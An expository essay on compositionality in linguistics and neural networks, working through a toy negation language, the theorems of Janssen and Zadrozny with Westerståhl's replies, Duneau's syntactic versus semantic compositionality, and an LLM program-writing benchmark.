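# Syntactic and semantic compositionality: does a neural model's internal structure match the function it computes?

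## Parts, rules and what a model computes

A language, or another system that builds complex expressions out of simpler ones, is compositional if the meaning of a complex expression depends only on its structure and the meanings of its constituents, the smaller units inside it. This is the usual form of the principle of compositionality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), most current work in semantics, the study of meaning, presupposes this principle.

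Philosophers and linguists first asked whether human languages are compositional, and researchers now ask the same about neural networks. A network can give exactly the answers that a compositional procedure would give without using such a procedure to reach them. In *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, Duneau (2025) uses "semantic compositionality" for claims about a model's answers and "syntactic compositionality" for claims about its internal structure.

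The word "only" in the principle rules out other direct influences on a sentence's meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* lists earlier conversation, the speaker's beliefs and intentions, objects in the surroundings, and even the sound of the words. These can still affect the sentence's meaning indirectly, through a single word, as when "she" refers to different people on different occasions.

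A three-word sentence from the Stanford entry, "Book thieves steal", is enough to show the machinery. Its atoms, the smallest units that the rules combine, are "book", "thieves" and "steal". One rule joins two nouns into a noun phrase. Another joins a noun or noun phrase and a verb into a sentence. Apply the first rule to "book" and "thieves", then the second to the result and "steal", and you get:

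[[book thieves] steal]

This derivation is called a parse tree when it is drawn with branching lines instead of brackets. Each unit that a rule takes as input is a constituent of the sentence, so "book thieves" and the three single words are all constituents. "Thieves steal" is not a constituent, because no step in this derivation joins those two words, even though they are adjacent and could form a sentence by themselves. Meanings combine in the same order as the words. "Book" and "thieves" yield people who steal books, and adding "steal" yields the claim that such people steal. A compositional account must therefore supply a meaning for each atom and an operation on meanings for each rule.

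Word order alone doesn't settle what a phrase means, because the same words in the same order can have two trees with different meanings. "Large horse painting", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia, is a painting of a large horse if "large" goes with "horse", and a large painting of a horse if "large" goes with "horse painting".

The principle of compositionality doesn't specify what the atoms are. Nefdt and Potts (2024) note in *Compositionality* that a linguist may treat "sleeps" as one atom or split it into "sleep" plus present tense, and may also treat "a lot of" as a single atom. So something is compositional only relative to a chosen set of atoms and rules.

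### Function and implementation

A mathematical function pairs each input with exactly one output. Addition, for example, pairs 2 and 3 with 5. A function doesn't specify how to get from the input to the output. Two children can compute the same function over small numbers, one by counting on her fingers and the other by recalling memorized sums. They differ in implementation, which here means the steps that produce the output.

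Philosophers were slow to apply this distinction to language, as *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) recounts. Rudolf Carnap formulated the compositionality principle and named it after his teacher, the logician Gottlob Frege, who never stated it explicitly. Carnap wanted it for artificial languages suited to mathematics and science, which he did not offer as models of how people talk. In the 1950s Noam Chomsky began to treat formal grammars as theories of natural languages, and Richard Montague, among others, extended the approach to meaning. The principle then became a hypothesis about people, that they understand a new sentence by working out its meaning from the words and the grammar.

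But a hypothesis about people needs more support than a fact about their language. Russin and colleagues illustrate this with a miniature language that the philosopher Gareth Evans described in 1985. Its 10 names and 10 predicates give 100 possible sentences. One way to specify their meanings is to list 20 word meanings and say how a name combines with a predicate. Another is to write 100 axioms, one per sentence. Both specifications give every sentence the same meaning, so the meanings alone don't show which one a given speaker has in her head. W. V. O. Quine and Crispin Wright doubted that behaviour could settle such questions. Evans thought one could find out by examining the speaker's internal states, or by introducing a new name and seeing whether she could use it with the old predicates.

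### A small language and five machines

A language even smaller than Evans's is enough for comparing machines. Its atoms are "hot", "cold" and "not". The first rule is that "hot" and "cold" are phrases, and the second is that putting "not" in front of a phrase makes another phrase. "Not not hot" therefore has the structure [not [not hot]], in which "not hot" is a constituent but "not not" is only a string, like "thieves steal" above. The second rule applies to its own results, so the three atoms generate infinitely many phrases, two for each number of "not"s.

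A model of this language takes in a phrase and outputs "yes" if the thing it describes is hot and "no" if it isn't. Everything is either hot or cold, so "cold" means "not hot". Each "not" reverses the value of what follows it. The correct answer for a phrase ending in "hot" is therefore "yes" when the number of "not"s is even and "no" when it is odd. For a phrase ending in "cold", the answers are reversed.

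Here are five machines that all take these phrases as input.

Machine A reads the phrase from right to left. It has one bit of memory, which it sets to 1 for "hot" or 0 for "cold" and flips at each "not". At the end it outputs "yes" for 1 and "no" for 0. Given "not not cold", the bit goes 0, 1, 0, and the answer is "no". These are the correct values of the constituents "cold", "not cold" and "not not cold", in that order.

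Machine B has a table with 22 rows, one for every phrase with up to ten "not"s, each listing the phrase and its correct answer. B looks up the whole input as a single string and outputs the answer in the matching row. It doesn't use the row for "not hot" when the input is "not not hot". Duneau calls this kind of model a "sentence dictionary". B gives no answer for phrases with more than ten "not"s because the table has no rows for them.

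Machine C adds one to a counter at each "not" and stores the last word. It checks whether the count is odd or even only when the phrase ends. If the count is even, C gives the same answer as it would for the last word alone. If it is odd, C gives the opposite answer. Halfway through a long phrase, C has a number such as 4 in memory, while A has a 0 or a 1.

Machine D gives correct answers for phrases with up to three "not"s and outputs "yes" for every phrase with four or more, whatever the last word. The mechanism hardly matters, since an eight-row table with "yes" as the default would produce the same outputs.

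Machine E skips every "not" and answers from the last word alone, so "hot" always gets "yes" and "cold" always gets "no".

These are their answers for phrases that end in "hot":

| Number of "not"s before "hot" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Machine A | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Machine B | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
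| Machine C | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Machine D | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Machine E | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A, B and C have the same row, and testing longer phrases does little to distinguish them. They agree on all 22 phrases in B's table, with "cold" as well as with "hot", so they compute the same function on that range. An eleventh "not" distinguishes B from the other two. A and C are both correct at every length, so no amount of testing inputs and outputs can show which of them is being tested.

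The machines still differ in ways that matter to an engineer. Changing one answer in B's table makes B give the wrong answer for that phrase only. Disabling the flip in A turns it into E, so it gives the wrong answer for every phrase with an odd number of "not"s.

D shows that tests on short phrases can miss a fault. It answers correctly for up to four "not"s before "hot", but the fourth answer is correct only by luck, because D defaults to "yes" and "yes" happens to be right. With "cold" at the end, the default is wrong at four "not"s, so the fault appears one step earlier. E, which cannot handle negation at all, still gets half of the phrases in the table right.

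### The 1988 challenge to neural networks

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit sums the signals it receives over weighted connections and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. Training adjusts the weights, and nobody writes rules or parse trees into the network. In the 1980s, such networks became popular as models of the mind, an approach called connectionism. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked this approach in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They defended the older "classical" view that thinking operates on symbols that, like sentences, have constituents.

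Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument starts from the observation that English speakers who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity. On the classical view it is expected, because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. But someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book could easily know one sentence and not the other, since each page can be learned without the rest. They argued that connectionist networks are like this learner, because having a unit for one thought has no implications for which other thoughts a network can represent.

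Machine B is a phrase book that lists all 22 phrases in its language, so it has no gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn dismissed "storing all the pairs that define a function" as an inappropriate trick, one that becomes unreasonable even for finite tasks once they demand enough memory. This seems right for natural language, since Nefdt and Potts judge the space of expressions that people can use to be so vast that memorisation could not account for it. But the trick does work for a language of 22 phrases, so anyone who infers from a model's correct answers that it has internal parts must first show that it could not have stored those answers.

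Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network can realise virtually any mapping from inputs to outputs, and that one could build a classical symbol system out of network units. They argued that such a network would merely be an implementation of a classical system and would offer no new theory of the mind. By "implementation" they mean whatever physically or mechanically realises an algorithm, one level below the algorithm's steps. Russin and colleagues present the argument as a dilemma: either networks fail to behave as compositional thinkers do, or they succeed by implementing a classical system.

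In 1993, David Chalmers found a flaw in the argument that networks can't be systematic. The argument rests on basic features of networks, which a network that implements a classical system also has. If it were sound, that network couldn't be systematic either, which nobody believes. The objection defeats the general proof but leaves open whether a network that nobody designed to be classical will learn to behave systematically, and what internal structure it will have if it does.

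For a long time, that question was about fairly weak networks. It became pressing when large language models, networks that learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, began to write grammatically complex sentences and working computer programs, which many theorists had thought required symbols. Like the connectionists of the 1980s, their designers had not built in constituent structure. In 2024, Russin and colleagues judged that current networks had plausibly escaped the first half of the dilemma, although many networks still failed to show the behaviour in question. Nefdt and Potts go further, writing that language models seem, at least in some instances, to carry out computations that correspond to a compositional analysis. Their claim is about the steps of the computation, which is where A and C differ, and good performance on new sentences is not enough to support it.

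## Compositional relative to a choice of rules

The same sentences allow many compositional analyses, so Duneau defines compositionality as a property of a process relative to a choice of rules. The process can be how a language assigns meanings to its sentences, the function a model computes, or the model's internal workings. The definition uses a grammar, a map from sentences to structures, and a map from structures to meanings. The language of "hot", "cold" and "not" is small enough that we can write down all three.

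### From a grammar to a meaning map

A grammar consists of finite sets of atoms, types and rules, with one type designated for complete sentences. Types are grammatical categories such as noun phrase. The small language needs only two types, *phrase* for "hot" and "cold" and *negator* for "not". One rule joins a negator and a phrase into a longer phrase. Complete sentences in this language also have the type phrase, so the machines can take any constituent except "not" as an input. English is harder to handle this way, because "thieves" is a constituent of many sentences but isn't true or false.

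The parse map e sends each sentence to its structure. For example, it sends "not not cold" to [not [not cold]]. Duneau typically requires any two valid derivations of a sentence to be equivalent, so one would have to treat an ambiguous string like "large horse painting" as two sentences.

The meaning map, g, gives each atom a value and each rule an operation on values, so the value of a larger structure follows from the values of its parts. g reproduces machine A's answers if it gives "hot" the value "yes", "cold" the value "no", and "not" the operation that swaps the two. The rule applies that operation to the value of the phrase that "not" combines with. For [not [not cold]], this yields "no", "yes" and "no", matching the 0, 1, 0 in A's memory.

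Duneau requires g to be a functor, a term from category theory. A category contains types and arrows between them. If one arrow leads from X to Y and another from Y to Z, you can join them into an arrow from X to Z. A functor translates one category into another so that translating two joined arrows gives the same result as translating each arrow and joining the translations. It also translates an arrow that does nothing into an arrow that does nothing.

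In the small language, "not" followed by a gap is an arrow from phrases to phrases. Composing it with itself gives "not not" followed by a gap. A functor that translates "not" as a swap must therefore translate "not not" as two swaps, which cancel out, and can't give "not not" a meaning of its own.

The parse map and the model face no such restriction. Duneau treats every sentence as a separate arrow that doesn't join to any other, so a map from sentences has no joins to preserve. Even a list of random answers counts as a functor on sentences, so the definition's only real restriction is the one on g.

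A model M is compositional relative to a syntax if M = e;g, where e maps sentences to structures, g maps structures to answers, and the semicolon means "followed by". Applying e and then g must give the same answer as M for every sentence. In Duneau's terms, the compositionality is syntactic if someone explicitly supplies g and semantic if some such g merely exists.

Machines A and C are always correct, so their answers satisfy the equation with the g above. B's answers satisfy it on the 22 phrases in its table. E's answers satisfy the equation with a different g, in which "not" does nothing, so a model can be compositional and still give wrong answers.

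The equation still excludes nearly all possible sets of answers. Suppose the only available values are "yes" and "no". Then g can give "hot" two possible meanings, "cold" two and "not" four, since "not" can swap the answers, leave them alone, always give "yes" or always give "no". Two of the 16 resulting meaning maps duplicate others, so only 14 of the 4,194,304 possible sets of answers for the 22 phrases satisfy the equation.

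### The substitution condition

Looking for a suitable g is awkward when all one has is the meanings. Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, gives a test that doesn't mention g. Write m for an assignment of meanings to expressions, including the constituents of larger ones. For each rule F there must be an operation G on meanings such that

m(F(a₁, …, aₖ)) = G(m(a₁), …, m(aₖ)).

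This holds exactly when replacing a constituent with another of the same type and value never changes the value of the whole (the substitution condition).

If G exists, swapping a constituent for another with the same value leaves G's inputs unchanged, so the value of the whole stays the same. Conversely, suppose that such swaps never change the value of the whole. Then you can write G as a table. To fill in the entry for the values v₁ to vₖ, find constituents that have those values and that the rule can join, join them, and enter the value of the result. Any other such constituents would give the same entry, by assumption. The tables for all the rules, together with the values of the atoms, define the meaning map.

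Machine D fails this test. It answers "yes" to both "not not hot" and "not not not not hot". With one more "not" in front of each, its answer to the first changes to "no", but its answer to the second stays "yes". No operation on answers can turn "yes" into "no" in one case and leave it as "yes" in the other.

Linguists argue against compositional theories in the same way, by giving two expressions with the same meaning and a context where they behave differently. Westerståhl cites a pair from Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof. "A man is walking in the park" is true in the same circumstances as "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park". But when "He whistles" comes next, "he" can refer to the man only after the first sentence. If meanings are just truth conditions, then the way English joins sentences into a discourse isn't compositional. Groenendijk and Stokhof concluded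 that meaning must include more than truth conditions.

Requiring the constituents to have the same type excludes swaps that produce nonsense. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "likely" and "probable" both fit into "It is ___ that the Spurs will win", but only "likely" fits into "The Spurs are ___ to win". The equivalence holds only in languages where words with the same meaning always fit into the same places, so "likely" and "probable" must get different meanings.

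The substitution condition is weak because it applies only to expressions that share a meaning. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia, "Le chien aboie" means that the dog barks, "Le chat aboie" that the cat dances and "Le chat pue" that the skunk eats. This assignment is absurd, but it meets the condition if no two French words are synonyms, because then there is nothing to swap. In general, as Westerståhl notes, any assignment that gives every expression a different meaning is compositional.

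### Other ways to group the same words

Machine C fits a grammar that groups the words differently from A's. This grammar has a type *word* for "hot" and "cold" and a type *block* for a run of "not"s. A single "not" is a block, and adding a "not" to a block makes a longer block. A phrase is either a word or a block followed by a word. The structure of "not not hot" is therefore [[not not] hot], in which "not not" is a constituent but "not hot" isn't.

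A meaning map for this grammar can assign each block its length. The rule that joins a block to a word then keeps the word's answer if the length is even and reverses it if the length is odd. C's counter holds these lengths. C's answers also fit A's grammar, since A and C give the same answers, but C never stores an answer for "not hot" while processing "not not hot".

The block grammar describes C's internal process well, but it makes the claim that C's answers are compositional empty. The machines give no answer for a block on its own, so a block can be assigned any meaning. If each block means its length, the joining rule can look up the answer for that length and word. Machine D's answers then count as compositional, and so do answers chosen by a coin toss for each phrase.

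An even easier way to make the claim trivial is to treat whole phrases as atoms. A grammar could have the 22 phrases in B's table as its atoms, each a complete sentence, and no rules for combining them. The meaning map is then the table itself, and changing any answer in it leaves it compositional relative to this grammar. Duneau's definition allows this because it requires only that the atoms, types and rules be finite in number. Duneau accepts that if a syntax has no interesting structure, being compositional relative to it isn't interesting either.

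Theo Janssen proved a general result of this kind in the 1980s. For any language whose sentences a computer program could list, and any assignment of meanings to those sentences, there is a grammar with finitely many operations relative to which the assignment is compositional. Some semanticists concluded that compositionality is a choice of method and can't be a factual claim. Westerståhl objects that the theorem supplies a new grammar without regard to any structure the sentences already had, and "without any given structure there just is no compositionality issue". Kracht also accepts the proof but argues that its notion of compositionality doesn't match our intuitions.

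Because of this objection, anyone who claims that a neural network is compositional should choose the grammar before looking at the answers, preferably on independent grounds, such as how linguists analyse the sentences.

### Zadrozny's theorem and the replies

Fixing the grammar isn't enough if one can still change the meanings. Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, published in 1994, proved that any assignment of meanings has a compositional counterpart from which one can recover the original. Start with expressions that combine two at a time, and write s.t for s combined with t. Let m be any assignment of meanings at all. Then there is a new assignment μ, whose meanings are functions, such that

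μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s).

The new meaning of a combination is the new meaning of one part applied to the new meaning of the other. Applying an expression's new meaning to the expression itself gives back its old meaning.

Zadrozny builds the new meaning of s, μ(s), as a list of input-output pairs. One pair maps s to its old meaning, and for every t that can follow s, another pair maps μ(t) to μ(s.t). In one of his examples, the new meaning of "high" contains a pair that maps the new meaning of "wall" to that of "high wall", and a separate pair that maps the new meaning of "seas" to that of "high seas", an idiom for the open sea. The idiom counts as compositional because the new meaning of "high" includes a pair specifically for it.

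The construction looks circular, since an expression that can combine with itself must appear in its own list. Ordinary set theory doesn't allow this, so Zadrozny used a version that does. Westerståhl shows that almost the same construction works with ordinary sets, so the problem doesn't come from the unusual set theory. Requiring computable meanings doesn't solve it either, because μ is computable whenever the language and the original meanings are.

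Westerståhl's main objection is that Zadrozny's construction eliminates synonyms. A counterexample to compositionality consists of two synonyms that give different results when you combine each with a third expression. In the construction, the list for each expression includes a pair that names that expression, so the two synonyms get different lists and no longer count as synonyms. This removes the counterexample without any reason to think the expressions differed in meaning. Applied to machine D, the construction would give "not not hot" and "not not not not hot" different meanings just because they are different phrases.

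Ali Kazmi and Francis Jeffry Pelletier published their own reply in the same year. According to Lappin and Zadrozny's *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, Kazmi and Pelletier's main complaint was also that the encoding misrepresents which expressions are synonyms. Lappin and Zadrozny respond in part by questioning how much depends on compositionality, since they argue that systematic theories of meaning need not be compositional.

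Westerståhl also points out that if such moves are allowed, a theorem is hardly necessary. Let the new meaning of every expression a be the pair

m′(a) = ⟨a, m(a)⟩,

which consists of the expression and its old meaning. No two expressions have the same pair, so m′ passes the substitution condition automatically, and the old meaning is right there in second place. This takes one line to prove and obviously reveals nothing about language. Westerståhl argues that the more elaborate theorems reveal no more than this.

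This seems right as a reply to anyone who thinks the theorem makes arguments about compositionality pointless. Groenendijk and Stokhof's pair of sentences is still a problem for the theory of meaning it was aimed at. But Zadrozny took the theorem to show only that a definition of compositionality needs to restrict which functions can combine meanings. He called a semantics "systematic" if it keeps to some chosen class of functions.

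Zadrozny illustrates this with numerals. If a grammar adds digits on the right, the value of the new numeral is 10 times that of the old one plus the new digit, so 15 followed by 7 gives 157. He proves that no polynomial, a formula made of sums and products, gives the right value if the grammar adds digits on the left.

The left-adding grammar fails even if the functions aren't restricted to polynomials. It builds "15" by putting 1 in front of "5" and "105" by putting 1 in front of "05", but "5" and "05" both stand for the number 5. This violates the substitution condition, so no function can compute the value of the whole from the values of the parts. You can fix this by letting a numeral mean a pair (v, k), where v is its value and k is its number of digits. Putting a digit d in front then gives the pair (d × 10ᵏ + v, k + 1), and you discard the number of digits at the end.

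The standard definition can also exclude things that almost everyone would call compositional. Trueman writes in *Determinate Compositionality* that first-order logic, the usual formal language of mathematics, doesn't meet the definition under its usual syntax and semantics, and calls this "embarrassing". The difficulty comes from formulas like "for every x, x is red". Whether this formula is true depends on whether "x is red" is true for all values of x, so the truth of "x is red" for a single value doesn't settle it.

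In 2001, Wilfrid Hodges asked whether meanings already assigned to some expressions, such as complete sentences, can be extended to the remaining parts in a compositional way. He proved that a compositional extension always exists if the existing assignment is compositional as far as it goes, every part occurs in some expression that already has a meaning, and expressions with the same meaning fit into the same places. Without the last two conditions, there may be no compositional extension. One extension, which Hodges calls "fregean", gives two parts the same meaning exactly when swapping them never makes a difference to the expressions that had meanings at the start. It is the only extension with this property, apart from the choice of labels for the meanings.

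### Rich meanings and a readout

The repair for numerals used a meaning that contained more than the final answer, followed by a readout, a last step that kept only the answer. Zadrozny's paper also uses a readout, in a variant of the theorem. He adds an end marker to each expression, like the full stop after a sentence, and the old meaning is recovered when the marker is reached.

Readouts are a natural part of a model. Duneau's framework allows them because a sentence's meaning there is usually a computation that simplifies to the answer. A neural network typically has a readout because its last layer turns a long list of numbers into an output. But if the internal meanings can be as rich as parse trees, a definition that allows a readout rules nothing out, even when the grammar is fixed in advance.

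To see this, take any model M and any syntax in which different sentences have different structures. Let g give every atom itself as its meaning. Let g give every rule the operation of building a tree, so that the meaning of a whole is a tree containing the meanings of its parts. This g respects the way that pieces plug together, because plugging trees together is all it does. The meaning of each sentence is then its own parse tree. Now define the readout r on these trees: given the tree for a sentence, r outputs whatever M outputs for that sentence. Different sentences have different trees, so r never has to give two answers for one tree. Therefore

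M = e;g;r

for every model M, which is what we wanted to prove.

For machine D, "not not hot" would mean [not [not hot]], and r would be D's complete list of answers. The composition only records the input, and the answer comes entirely from r after the composition has finished.

Philosophers have debated a similar move. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal on which the meaning of "dogs chase cats" is a structure containing the meanings of its words, arranged as the words are. Such a theory is compositional whatever the words mean. One reply is that "cow" and "brown cow" should mean the same general kind of thing, such as a property, but the proposal gives "cow" a simple meaning and "brown cow" a compound one. Another reply, which rightly places the difficulty in the readout, is that you would still have to get from the structure to the conditions under which the sentence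 is true. It is far from obvious how to do this for "this is my pet fish" from only a stereotype of pets and a stereotype of fish.

### Counting the meanings

One way to make the definition nontrivial again is to limit the number of different meanings. The parse-tree construction needs a separate meaning for every phrase, while Machine A uses only two, however long the phrases are.

The smallest number of meanings that a model needs doesn't depend on how cleverly we design g. A context separates two phrases if the model gives different answers when you put each phrase into it. In the small language, a context is zero or more "not"s in front of the phrase. If a context separates two phrases, they must have different meanings. If they had the same meaning, g would give the same meaning to the two longer phrases, and the readout would give both the same answer.

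Two phrases can share a meaning if no context separates them. They can still share one after "not" is put in front of both, because any context that separated the longer phrases would, with the extra "not" added to it, separate the shorter ones. So the rule for "not" can operate on the shared meanings. The readout can too, since phrases with the same meaning get the same answer when nothing stands in front of them. This is Hodges's fregean extension for the case where only complete sentences, closed off by an end marker, start out with meanings.

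For the correct answers, two meanings are enough. "Hot" and "not cold" get the same answer no matter how many "not"s you add, and every other phrase behaves like either "hot" or "cold". Machine D needs five:

| Phrases that share a meaning for D | No "not" added | 1 added | 2 added | 3 added | 4 or more added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hot" | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| "not hot", "cold" | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
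| "not not hot", "not cold" | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "not not not hot", "not not cold" | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| All longer phrases | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each row differs from the others, so no two of these meanings can be merged. D is compositional with five meanings but not with four or fewer. A similar machine that was right for up to four "not"s instead of three would need six meanings, and each further "not" would require one more.

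The drawback of memorising is clearer in machine B. If we count B's giving no answer to phrases with more than ten "not"s as a third possible answer, every phrase in the table needs its own meaning. This is because you can work out a phrase's length from how many "not"s you can add before B stops answering, and then its last word from B's answer. All the phrases that are too long share one more meaning, for a total of 23. On the 22 phrases in the table alone, however, two meanings are enough for B, as they are for A.

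The number of meanings needed depends only on the function, not on how a machine computes it. C's counter can take any value, but C needs only two meanings because it gives the same answers as A. E also needs only two, although it gets half of the phrases wrong.

Some functions need infinitely many meanings. One example is a machine that answers "yes" exactly when the number of "not"s is a perfect square (0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). With finitely many meanings, adding "not"s one at a time must eventually repeat a meaning. From then on the meanings cycle, and so do the answers. But the gaps between squares keep growing, so this machine's answers never settle into a cycle. Any finite limit on the number of meanings therefore rules out this machine on the infinite language.

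For a finite set of phrases, requiring the number of meanings to be finite doesn't rule out any set of answers. Any answers to 22 phrases are compositional if 22 meanings are allowed, because each phrase can have its own meaning. A's result is impressive because it needs only two meanings for 22 phrases, or for infinitely many.

### Short descriptions as a measure

A related idea is to measure how much the rules shorten the description of the answers. In his later paper *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, Zadrozny admitted that he had given examples of systematic semantics but no technical definition. He also noted that, by his theorem, one could assign meanings to the letters of the alphabet so that the ordinary meaning of every sentence was a function of the meanings of its letters. To exclude such cases, he proposed defining a compositional semantics as the simplest semantics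 that obeys the principle of compositionality. This makes compositionality a matter of degree, since one account can be simpler than another.

Elmoznino and colleagues proposed a newer definition along these lines in 2024. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given thing. As Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, state it, the compositionality of a dataset with inputs X and outputs Y is

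K(Y) / K(Y|X).

K(Y) is the length of the shortest program that prints all the outputs, and K(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that does so given the inputs. The ratio is high if the outputs look complicated alone but are easy to produce from the inputs. For example, the inputs could be a long list of phrases in random order, with a random number of "not"s in each. The correct answers look like coin tosses, so K(Y) is large, but a program given the phrases only has to do what machine A does. If the answers really are coin tosses, the phrases hardly help and the ratio stays near 1. It also stays near 1 if every answer is "yes", because a short program can print that list without using the phrases. Duneau mentions that the definition by functors allows this last case, in which the meaning map sends everything to the same thing.

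The ratio doesn't depend on a grammar, which is convenient but changes what it measures, because a short program can use the inputs in any way. The machine that answers "yes" for perfect squares is easy to program, so it can get a high ratio on a long enough list, yet it needs infinitely many meanings relative to A's grammar. The ratio alone therefore can't show whether a model builds its answers from particular constituents.

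Another drawback of Kolmogorov complexity is that no program can compute it in general. Finding a short program gives only an upper bound. Xu and colleagues turn this search for short programs into a test for language models. They show a model a complete dataset, ask it to write a program that reproduces the outputs, and score the program. They intended this as an alternative to tests on supposedly unseen combinations, which may already be in the model's training data.

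Xu and colleagues' task turns strings of four letters into grids of 16 cells. Each letter has two possible values and determines four of the cells, so there are 16 strings. They measure the length of a program by the size of the table of input and output values it contains. A program that handles each letter separately needs a table of size 40, while one that lists all 16 examples needs 320. Each wrong output adds 20, as if the correct example had to be added to the table. The score runs from 0 for a total of 320 or more to 100 for a total of 40.

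Xu and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 on average when each letter controlled one row of the grid, 57.1 when each letter controlled a square block of cells, 27.3 for columns and 0.7 for cells scattered at random. No model scored above 10 on scattered cells. o3-mini's programs for these cells were almost always correct, but their tables had an average size of 318 because it had written out nearly every example, much as machine B does. By contrast, GPT-4o scored 0 for rows because its programs had small tables but got nearly all of the 16 examples wrong.

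In all four arrangements, four letters each control four cells, and a program with a table of size 40 exists. The arrangements are therefore equally compositional, and the drop in scores measures how hard it was for the models to notice the rule. The scores also concern only the programs that the models wrote about the examples. Xu and colleagues treat such a program as an expression of the model's understanding, but a model could write down the rule of machine A and still produce its own answers in some other way.

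## The structure of a model and the function it computes

Duneau defines syntactic and semantic compositionality formally, but the definitions and the explanations around them put the difference between the two in different places.

| | Syntactic compositionality (Definition 18) | Semantic compositionality (Definition 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | M = e;g | M = e;g |
| Condition on the meaning map g | g is a functor that someone has explicitly specified | g is a functor that exists, whether or not anyone has specified it |
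| What the notion concerns, in Duneau's prose | The internal structure of a model | The function a model implements |

Both columns contain the same equation, so the formal definitions differ only in whether someone has written g down. That difference depends on what people know, while a model's internal structure would be the same even if nobody had studied it.

Duneau's text supports both readings. In one passage, the difference "boils down to whether or not we can explicitly break the analysis down" by means of a syntax. Semantic compositionality also includes cases where we could use g but choose to rely only on its existence, so the two notions look like two ways of analysing the same model. But Duneau separates them only for models, where the implementation matters, and not for languages and tasks, where it doesn't. That makes sense only if syntactic compositionality is about how a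 model works.

### A meaning map on paper and in the machine

Machine B, the table with 22 rows, shows how much the readings can differ. The g that fits machine A, with "not" as a swap, also fits B. B therefore satisfies Definition 18 on the phrases in its table, even though no part of B performs a swap.

Changing the table's entry for "not hot" changes only B's answer to "not hot". If B got its answer to "not not hot" by swapping its answer to "not hot", both answers would change. Perhaps g explains how the person who filled in the table worked out the entries, but it doesn't explain how B answers.

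In the opposite case, a network has learned to flip a bit at each "not", as machine A does, so it works through g, but nobody has examined it or written g down. Read literally, Definition 18 applies to the network only once someone states g, even though stating g doesn't change the network. For the small language, finding g could take minutes, since there are only 16 candidates and one can compare each with the network's answers on any number of phrases. It could take far longer for a realistic grammar. Duneau points out that a model may be anything, including a neural network, a lookup table or a set of painstaking human annotations, and that finding a specific g and proving that it fits may be very difficult.

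Duneau recognizes this problem when discussing explanation. If a model is a sentence dictionary like B, a compositional account of it is "causally disconnected from the actual implementation" and has no real bearing on why the model behaves as it does. Duneau therefore aims to explain only models for which e followed by g "is what is actually implemented". The formal definition doesn't include this requirement, but without it syntactic compositionality would not be a claim about internal structure.

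Duneau doesn't go deeply into the philosophy of explanation, so "actually implemented" needs a fuller definition. A reasonable one is that a model implements g if, on the way to its answer, it computes the value of each constituent from the values of its parts, using the operation that g assigns to the rule. Changing the value of a part should then change the result as g specifies. For example, flipping A's bit just after A processes "not cold" in "not not cold" changes its answer from "no" to "yes".

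### What follows from what

Syntactic compositionality implies semantic compositionality relative to the same syntax, on both readings. On one reading, someone has written down a suitable g, so a suitable g exists. On the other, the model computes its answers through g, so they are the answers that e followed by g would give.

The converse fails on both readings, for different reasons. If syntactic compositionality only requires that someone has written down g, a model can lack it because nobody has found g yet. If it requires the model to compute its output using g, a model can lack it permanently. Machine C never has a value for "not hot" in memory, so it would still lack syntactic compositionality in this sense if someone found g.

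A meaning map from one model can also apply to another. A computes its answers through g, and C always gives the same answers as A, so C's answers also fit g. We can therefore show that an opaque model is semantically compositional without examining its internals, but this doesn't establish whether it works like the transparent model.

With A's grammar, and with the answers as the only values, the five machines come out like this:

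| Machine | Do its answers fit some g? | Does it run through that g? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B, on the 22 phrases in its table | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | No |
| D | No | No |
| E | Yes, if "not" does nothing | Yes |

B's first "yes" doesn't hold for the whole language. B answers "yes" to both "hot" and "hot" with ten "not"s in front. With one more "not" in front of each, B answers "no" to the first and gives no answer to the second, which violates the substitution condition.

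D gets "no" twice because a model can't compute its answers using a map that those answers don't fit. D's answers do fit a map that uses the five richer meanings and a readout. One could build a version of D that computes its answers using those five meanings, but the eight-row table with a default doesn't do so.

It seems fair to count E as compositional in both senses, though this is debatable because a machine that skips "not" could be said to apply no operation at all. The operation that g assigns to "not" in E's case is to leave the value unchanged, and E does this by skipping the word.

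The "no" for C depends on the grammar. C does run through a meaning map for the block grammar, which groups the "not"s together. Any set of answers fits that grammar, but A and B don't run through a meaning map for it, so a grammar too permissive to distinguish between functions can still distinguish between mechanisms. Even the degenerate grammar with 22 whole phrases as atoms is useful here, because B runs through it, which means that B is a table.

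### Interpreting a model through its parts

Duneau uses the stronger notion to define when people can understand a model through its components. The definition involves the model, whose outputs need only cover the possible answers to a task, and a second process that assigns meanings people can understand. Both start from the same sentences. Under the informal Definition 2, a model is compositionally interpretable if it is syntactically compositional relative to the syntax of those human meanings, written e\*. Definition 21 explicitly requires both the model and the human meanings to be syntactically compositional relative to e\*.

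Because people and machine A use the same syntax, we can match the parts of their interpretations. "Not" stands for negation for people, so the flip is A's version of negation. We can also match fragments that aren't complete phrases. "Not not" followed by a gap is a double negation for people and two flips for A, and both cancel out. We can study such fragments on a small scale and use the results to understand what the model does with longer inputs.

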